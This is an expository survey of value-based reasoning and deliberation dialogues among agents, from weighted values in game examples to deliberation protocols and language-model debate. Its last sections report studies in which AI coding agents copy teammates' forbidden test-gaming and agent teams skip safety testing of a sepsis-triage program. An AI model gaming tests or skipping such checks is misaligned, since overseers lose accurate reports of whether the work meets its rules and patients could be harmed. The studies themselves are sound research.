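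In *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon instead use numbers. The agent gives its most important value a weight of 1 and each other value a fraction of that weight. It can then calculate the expected utility of an action from the values that each outcome would promote or harm.

They apply this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A player can always make sure of getting 1, so they count gains and losses from there. Suppose a player cares half as much about the other player's money as about her own:

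| Her choice | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 | −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1 |
| Defect | 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 | 0 |

If the other player cooperates with probability p, her expected utilities are:

EU(cooperate) = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

EU(defect) = 3.5p

The two are equal when p is two-thirds. Below that, she should cooperate, even with someone who will probably defect, because doing so takes 1 from her and gives the other player 4, which is worth 2 to her.

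So far, the method is just expected utility with several values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Argument Schemes for Reasoning About the Actions of Others* turns the calculation back into an argument by letting a critic challenge each number. In its example, two people discuss what a player should do. One recommends defecting, because it always earns the player more money. The other replies that the player should also care about the other player's payoff, and that if she gives that payoff half weight, she should cooperate when p is below 0.67.

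The first can answer that a weight of a half is too high. At a weight of a quarter or less, cooperating is never better than defecting. He can also argue that the other player will probably cooperate, which puts p above 0.67. His opponent might then add guilt about defecting against someone who cooperates. If guilt has a weight of 1, the 3.5 in the table falls to 2.5, and cooperating is better for every value of p.

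People can also agree on the action without agreeing on the numbers. If one person gives the other player's money a weight of 0.5 and a second person gives it 0.35, their thresholds for p are about 0.67 and 0.30. If both think p is around 0.2, both should recommend cooperating. In Doyle's terms, the choice is then rational and not merely reasonable.

The calculation has a weakness when an action has more than two possible outcomes. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that if the agent doesn't get the outcome it wants, it gets the worst one, because this gives a safe lower limit. If a flight has a 90 percent chance of arriving on time, almost all of the remaining 10 percent is the chance of a delay. The formula would treat all 10 percent as the chance of a crash, so nobody who used it would fly. An agent that has even rough probabilities for the other outcomes should use them.

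Weights also bring back part of the problem Atkinson and colleagues raised in 2006, because the agent needs to know how much it cares about each value before it can calculate. But here nobody has to fix the weights in advance. A critic can dispute them, and the agents need to make them only as precise as the decision requires. A ranking will be enough for many decisions, but when a small gain in one value competes with a large loss in another, it seems hard to decide without some estimate of size.

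Atkinson and Bench-Capon examined whether weighted values describe how people decide by comparing them with results from the Ultimatum Game. In this game, one player offers to share a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but a review of 37 papers found that players offered 40 percent of the sum on average and rejected 16 percent of offers.

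In *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*, a player who gave generosity a weight of 1 and their own money 0.3 would offer an equal share, while one who cared only about their own money would make a low offer. These offers roughly matched a study of 15 small societies, where people who hunted whales together offered much more than people who rarely worked with anyone outside their families. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon chose the weights after seeing the results, so the match is weak evidence. As a better test, they propose measuring people's values with a questionnaire and then predicting how they will play.

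## Conversations for deciding together

Two people who disagree about how much a pleasant street is worth could exchange arguments without ever reaching a decision. To reach one, they also need to know what the conversation is for, what each of them may say and what counts as agreement. Researchers have written rules that specify these things for programs that decide together. Most of the rules build on a classification of conversations that Walton and the philosopher Erik Krabbe published in 1995.

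### Six kinds of dialogue

Tang, Norman and Parsons summarize the six types in *Agent-based Dialogues to Support Plan Execution by Human Teams*. The examples below concern two visitors crossing a town.

| Dialogue | What the participants are doing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One asks a question that the other can probably answer | A visitor asks a local which street is shorter |
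| Inquiry | They look for an answer that none of them has | The visitors measure both streets on a map |
| Persuasion | One tries to get another to accept a view | One visitor tries to convince the other that Walnut Street is shorter |
| Negotiation | They divide something scarce, and each wants as much as possible | They bargain over their only umbrella |
| Deliberation | They decide together what to do | They choose a street |
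| Eristic | They quarrel, and each wants to win | They blame each other for getting lost |

Real conversations often combine several types, and Walton and Krabbe didn't claim that their list was complete. Tang and colleagues add a type in which people pass on news that nobody asked for. They found it in transcripts of human teams on simulated military operations.

Deliberation can look like negotiation, since both may end in an agreement about what to do. *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons, 2001) distinguishes them by how participants treat information. People deliberating may judge the options by different standards, but they aren't defending private interests, so they gain by sharing what they know and prefer. In a negotiation, a seller who reveals the lowest price she would accept will probably get no more than that. If participants start to withhold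 what they know or prefer, Hitchcock and colleagues would call the conversation a negotiation.

*A Denotational Semantics for Deliberation Dialogues* (McBurney and Parsons, 2005) instead treats negotiation as deliberation about how to divide a scarce resource. A family that divides an inheritance by asking who needs what is negotiating under this definition but not under the earlier one. The earlier definition is more useful for designing an agent, because it determines whether the agent should reveal what it knows.

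Sharing information can reverse a decision. Suppose three colleagues are choosing between two restaurants. They all know the same two advantages of the first. The second has three advantages, but each colleague knows a different one. Without talking, they would all vote for the first restaurant, because each knows two advantages of it and only one of the second. If they pooled their knowledge, they would prefer the second, by three advantages to two.

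Hitchcock and colleagues make the same general point, that the best option for a group can look worse to every member. They conclude that designers shouldn't restrict each agent to proposals it can justify on its own. In the example, that restriction would stop anyone from suggesting the second restaurant.

### Persuasion and deliberation over dinner

Persuasion about an action is harder to distinguish from deliberation, because people can use the same sentences in both. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton, in *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues*, compare the two with an example in which the same three people choose a restaurant twice. Harry wants Thai food, Jane wants food that is good and healthy, and George wants good food as cheaply as possible. They can go to the Thai Palace, La Zingara (Italian) or Nosh (fast food).

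In the persuasion dialogue, Harry proposes the Thai Palace and has to satisfy George and Jane. He says a colleague recommended the food, and tells Jane that Thai dishes contain lots of vegetables. George thinks Nosh must be good because students like it, but Harry replies that students tend to choose cheap food that isn't very good. George then points out that a taxi to the Thai Palace would add $10 each. That brings the price to $25, the same as La Zingara, so no good restaurant is cheaper, and George and Jane accept.

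In the deliberation dialogue, nobody starts out committed to a restaurant. The three suggest features that might matter, and a feature becomes part of the group's rule when someone else endorses it. They agree on good food, atmosphere and wine, which rules out Nosh. They then choose La Zingara because it is closer, although nobody's private rule included distance.

So the same people, with the same tastes and facts, ended up at different restaurants in the two dialogues. Both restaurants satisfied Jane and George's private rules. The outcome of the persuasion dialogue depended on what Harry had proposed. He had no such advantage in the deliberation dialogue, where nobody took up his preference for Thai food.

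The tiebreaker, distance, deserved more discussion than it got, because a group can agree on a criterion without agreeing on why it matters. La Zingara is five minutes away and the Thai Palace ten, but in the example's data, a meal takes 90 minutes at La Zingara and 60 at the Thai Palace, so the Thai Palace would save 25 minutes overall. Choosing by distance suited Jane, who was hungry, but someone who had to get up early might have preferred the Thai Palace.

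The type of dialogue also changes what a remark commits the speaker to. When George says in the persuasion dialogue that the Thai Palace is far away, he is giving Harry a condition to meet. In the deliberation dialogue, he is suggesting that the group should care about distance. If Harry thinks they are deliberating and George thinks Harry is trying to persuade him, Harry may treat George's condition as a suggestion that the group can drop.

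Someone being persuaded may rely only on their own preferences throughout, much like Walker's autonomous hearer. Deliberation requires more compromise. Harry accepts a restaurant he would have rejected under his private rule. This doesn't make him a helpful agent, because he took part in making the group's rule and could have refused to endorse it.

### The eight-stage protocol

McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons (2007), in *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*, set out what they describe as the first formal framework for deliberation dialogues. It developed from their 2001 paper. Each dialogue is about a "governing question", such as where to go for dinner, and the participants discuss it using six kinds of sentence:

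- An action is something the group might do or recommend.
- A goal is a future state that someone wants.
- A constraint limits which actions are possible.
- A perspective is a criterion for judging actions, such as economic cost.
- A fact describes how things stand outside the conversation.
- An evaluation judges an action against a goal, constraint or perspective.

Labeling the sentences shows participants what kind of answer each one needs. They can check a fact, but they have to ask whether the group accepts a perspective.

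The 2007 protocol permits ten moves. Participants can open a dialogue, enter it or withdraw from it. They can propose a sentence, assert it or retract an earlier assertion. They can say they prefer one action to another, or ask someone to justify an assertion. They can also move that the group adopt an action, or reject one.

Each participant has a commitment store, a public record of what they have asserted and which actions they have said they prefer. If someone asks a speaker to justify an assertion, the speaker must either retract it or try to persuade the questioner, so a persuasion dialogue can take place inside a deliberation. Proposals don't go into the store, so people can suggest odd ideas without having to defend them.

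In the 2001 version, a participant can say that she prefers one action to another only after someone has evaluated both, so the others always have an evaluation to dispute.

The table follows two people, Ana and Ben, through all eight stages as they decide how to walk to work.

| Stage | Purpose | What Ana and Ben do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Raise the governing question | Ana asks which way they should walk, and Ben joins in |
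| Inform | Discuss goals, constraints, perspectives and facts | Ana asserts the goal of arriving by nine and the fact that it is 8:40. Ben proposes quietness as a perspective |
| Propose | Suggest actions | Ana proposes Walnut Street, and Ben proposes Chestnut Street |
| Consider | Evaluate the proposals | Ana asserts that Walnut Street takes 15 minutes and Chestnut Street 25. Ben asserts that Walnut Street is noisy |
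| Revise | Change the proposals in response | Ana proposes leaving Walnut Street halfway and cutting through the park |
| Recommend | Ask for a decision | After Ben asserts that the park route is quiet and takes 18 minutes, Ana moves that they take it, and Ben agrees |
| Confirm | Commit to the decision | Both assert that they will take the park route |
| Close | End the dialogue | Ben withdraws, which ends a dialogue between two people |

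Ben's remark about the park route is an evaluation, so the pair briefly return to the Consider stage before Ana asks for a decision. The rules allow this. Hitchcock and colleagues give these restrictions on the order:

- Open comes first and happens only once.
- The participants must go through Inform at least once before any other stage except Open and Close.
- Someone must propose an action before the group can consider, revise, recommend or confirm one.
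- Confirm can only follow Recommend, and once everyone has confirmed, the dialogue must close.

Otherwise, participants can move between stages as often as they like. In the paper's example, three people discuss the possible health risks of mobile phones. One proposes banning their sale, and another objects that this would be expensive. The first suggests limiting their use instead. A third participant takes the group back to the Inform stage by raising feasibility as a new perspective, and judges the limit impractical.

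Under Walker's collaborative principle, silence counts as acceptance, but the 2001 protocol requires every participant to assert their support for a recommendation, and to do so again in the Confirm stage. A participant who disagrees can therefore block a recommendation by saying nothing. This would be tedious for a small decision like choosing a lamp, but it prevents a group from mistaking inattention for agreement.

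Requiring everyone's support also gives each participant a veto. Hitchcock and colleagues adopted this rule for simplicity and suggested majority voting as an alternative. *Modeling Deliberation in Teamwork* (Dunin-Kȩplicz, Strachocka and Verbrugge, 2011) describes a four-stage protocol in which a leader collects proposals, holds a vote, invites objections and announces the decision. Anyone who objects to the winning proposal can try to persuade the leader to change it.

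Their example shows why the third stage is useful. A team of machines has to clear snow from an office roof and the ground around it. The snow plow proposes clearing the ground before the roof, and the helicopter proposes the opposite order. The plow's plan wins the vote. But if snow from the roof would land on the cleared ground, the helicopter has a good objection, however many machines voted for the plow's plan.

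Neither protocol ensures a good decision, because the rules limit what participants may say but don't help them choose what is worth saying. For example, an agent that never thinks of the park route can follow every rule and still walk down a noisy street. Hitchcock and colleagues propose giving each agent separate mechanisms for tasks such as recognizing that a decision is needed, generating options and evaluating them, but they describe these mechanisms only in outline.

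### When the question itself changes

Ana and Ben found a better route by changing a proposal, but sometimes people discover they have been asking the wrong question. In *Deliberation, Practical Reasoning and Problem-solving*, Walton and Toniolo (2016) distinguish two types of deliberation. In a dilemma, the participants choose between fixed options, such as whether to legalize assisted suicide. In problem-solving, they start with something that needs fixing and work out the options as they learn more. Walton and Toniolo think philosophers have concentrated on dilemmas, and that most existing computer models suit dilemmas better.

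One of their examples is a couple deciding between a Volvo, which she prefers because it is safe, and a Porsche, which he likes for its style. They then read in a buying guide that a Toyota Camry has the best repair record and did well in crash tests. The Camry gives them a third option, which addresses their shared concern about cost as well as her concern about safety.

In another example, two designers are deciding where to put litter bins in a railway carriage. They consider putting them under the tables, under the seats and beside the aisle. Then the customer asks for fewer bins, which rules out all three positions. One designer suggests collecting the rubbish automatically, and this leads to small bins under the windows with a conveyor belt behind them. Nobody could have listed that option at the start, because it meets a requirement the customer hadn't yet given.

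Walton, Toniolo and Norman (2014), in *Missing Phases of Deliberation Dialogue for Real Applications*, object that the eight-stage model can't handle such changes properly. As they read it, participants can assert new facts only in the Inform stage and are assumed to know the circumstances by the end of it. An agent trying to repair a printer might follow the instructions, fail, and then propose following the same instructions again, because the failure was never added to the shared information.

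This objection seems too strong, at least against the 2001 version. Participants in that version can return to the Inform stage whenever they like, as the third speaker did in the discussion of mobile phones. The Revise stage explicitly includes changing the governing question, and participants can propose a new question because questions are a seventh kind of sentence. The 2007 list of six kinds leaves questions out, which makes such a change harder to express.

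Walton and Toniolo later narrowed the objection. They accept that the Revise stage lets agents propose changes to the issue, but point out that a proposal leaves the commitment stores unchanged. If the printer is still broken, an agent should assert this rather than just suggest it. The protocol also has no move that records which new fact led the group to change its options.

They and Norman suggest three alterations:

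- The agents keep a shared store of knowledge that stays open until the dialogue closes, so they can add and delete facts at any time.
- A "disclose" move lets an agent volunteer information without waiting for a question.
- A "revise" move adds or removes options and links the change to the information that prompted it.

The third would be the most useful to someone reviewing the decision later. If the buying guide turned out to be wrong about the Camry's repairs, the couple could see that they had started to consider the car because of that error.

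Walton and colleagues tested the disclose move with pairs of simulated agents whose plans interfered with each other. For example, one agent might want to cut off a contaminated water supply that the other needs for a field hospital. Each plan had about 5 objectives and 50 actions, and each pair had between 20 and 80 conflicts. A dialogue succeeded if the agents agreed on an action or an alternative without either dropping a goal. Across 275 pairs of plans, 64.51 percent of dialogues succeeded when agents could disclose information, compared with 40.69 percent when they couldn't.

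This is good evidence for letting agents volunteer information, but not for the claim about changing circumstances. The disclosed information was new to the hearer, but the speaker usually knew it from the start as part of its own plan. The experiment also didn't test the revise move. The situation resembles the example of the three colleagues and the two restaurants, where a group misses a good option because nobody has all the facts. Walker's reminders in Design-World worked differently, since they repeated facts the hearer had already stored.

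If new information can always reopen the question, the participants also need a way to stop. Walton and colleagues list ten criteria for a successful deliberation, including whether the information was accurate and whether the participants considered all the proposals they should have. When there isn't time to meet these criteria, the group can vote. The criterion about proposals is hard for participants to apply, because they can't easily tell which options they have failed to think of. Walton and colleagues also suggest having outsiders review a transcript afterwards, and the criterion works better for them.

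They argue that a deliberation can be worthwhile even without a decision, if the participants come to understand the arguments better. This is reasonable when the participants can continue later, like a couple choosing a house, but less so when the decision can't wait, as when two agents have to decide whether to turn off the water.

### Debate and voting among language models

Language models make it easy to test whether talking improves decisions. In a typical debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again, perhaps for several rounds. The final answer is usually chosen by vote, with the most common answer winning. If the group does better than a single copy, the improvement could come from the discussion or just from the vote.

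Voting can help a lot by itself. Suppose three agents are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The group gains more than eight points by voting without discussion, so a fair test of debate has to compare it with voting rather than with one agent.

In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li compared debate with voting on seven sets of test questions and found that most of the gains people had credited to debate came from voting. In their mathematical model of debate, an agent that starts with a 60 percent chance of giving the right answer has, on average, the same chance after hearing the others. Some agents move toward the truth and others away from it, and these changes cancel out.

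Debate also takes more computing than asking a model once. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang and colleagues, also 2025) compared five debate methods with simpler ones, using four models and nine sets of questions. Debate often did no better than taking the most common of several answers from one model, even when the debate used considerably more computing. Combining different models improved the debates.

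These results are less discouraging for deliberation than they may seem. Copies of one model that read the same question have no private facts to exchange, unlike the three colleagues or the agents with conflicting plans. They can still point out each other's mistakes, but are likely to make similar ones. Different models have more to offer each other, which may be why mixing them helped. The experiments also used questions with known answers, so the agents never had to agree on what they wanted.

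### Copying a teammate's cheat

An agent that reads other agents' work can pick up bad habits as well as good ideas. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

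When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed what code each member had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Comparisons within a live team could mislead because some problems may make every agent more tempted to cheat, but Vaid also controlled what agents saw. Including one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

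The others may have copied because they took acceptance as permission. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. The instructions for teams also included a sentence stating that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when Vaid gave them that sentence, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when Vaid removed it.

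The other explanation is that the agents learned how to cheat from the record, which would explain why most still copied after the audit. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34 percent) cheated anyway. That rate is hard to interpret alone, because 33 percent of agents in an earlier experiment had cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

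The copying agents may have been right that cheating would work but wrong to cheat. An accepted cheat is good evidence that the system will accept another, but not that the rule has changed, since the instructions still prohibited cheating. An agent that decided what to believe separately from what to do, as Walker's model does, could learn from the record that cheating works and still refuse to do it.

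A reason from a teammate did change some agents' behavior. When an honest agent posted a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, the number of cheats fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. The warning was much less effective when the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat. 82 percent of agents then cheated despite reading the warning, compared with 20 percent when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

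Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbors' work. On the first problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and it isn't clear how often agents would copy a teammate's mistake if the rule were less explicit or the benefit less obvious.

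### Checking less in a team

Agents can also neglect a problem because they have teammates. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

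No program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

Somebody therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept in order to save money. A single agent made this decision for the whole program. In a team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who each wrote one part and couldn't message each other.

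With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and was 12 to 17 points with the other models. So a model's behavior alone, or in one kind of team, does not reliably predict how it will behave in another kind of team.

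To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams using Mythos Preview did all three less often. Across all the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher on safety than teams. Adjusting for the three behaviors reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so the behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the original difference.

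That percentage may be too high. The model reading the transcripts had access to each program's results, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The programmers may not have been careless, since each had instructions to write only one part, and an agent that rewrites everyone else's work can also do damage. But if every agent decides only about its own part, nobody weighs the missed cases against the savings. In the terms of the eight-stage protocol, the team never deliberated about its governing question.

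Giving the agents more chances to talk didn't reliably solve this. A group chat helped somewhat in the sepsis task with the two most capable models, but having the agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole program and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code.

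Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole program's safety didn't close the gap in the sepsis task. This suggests a risk in the Confirm stage, where each participant has to approve the group's decision. If they all assume that someone else has checked it, they can approve it unanimously even though nobody has tested the program.
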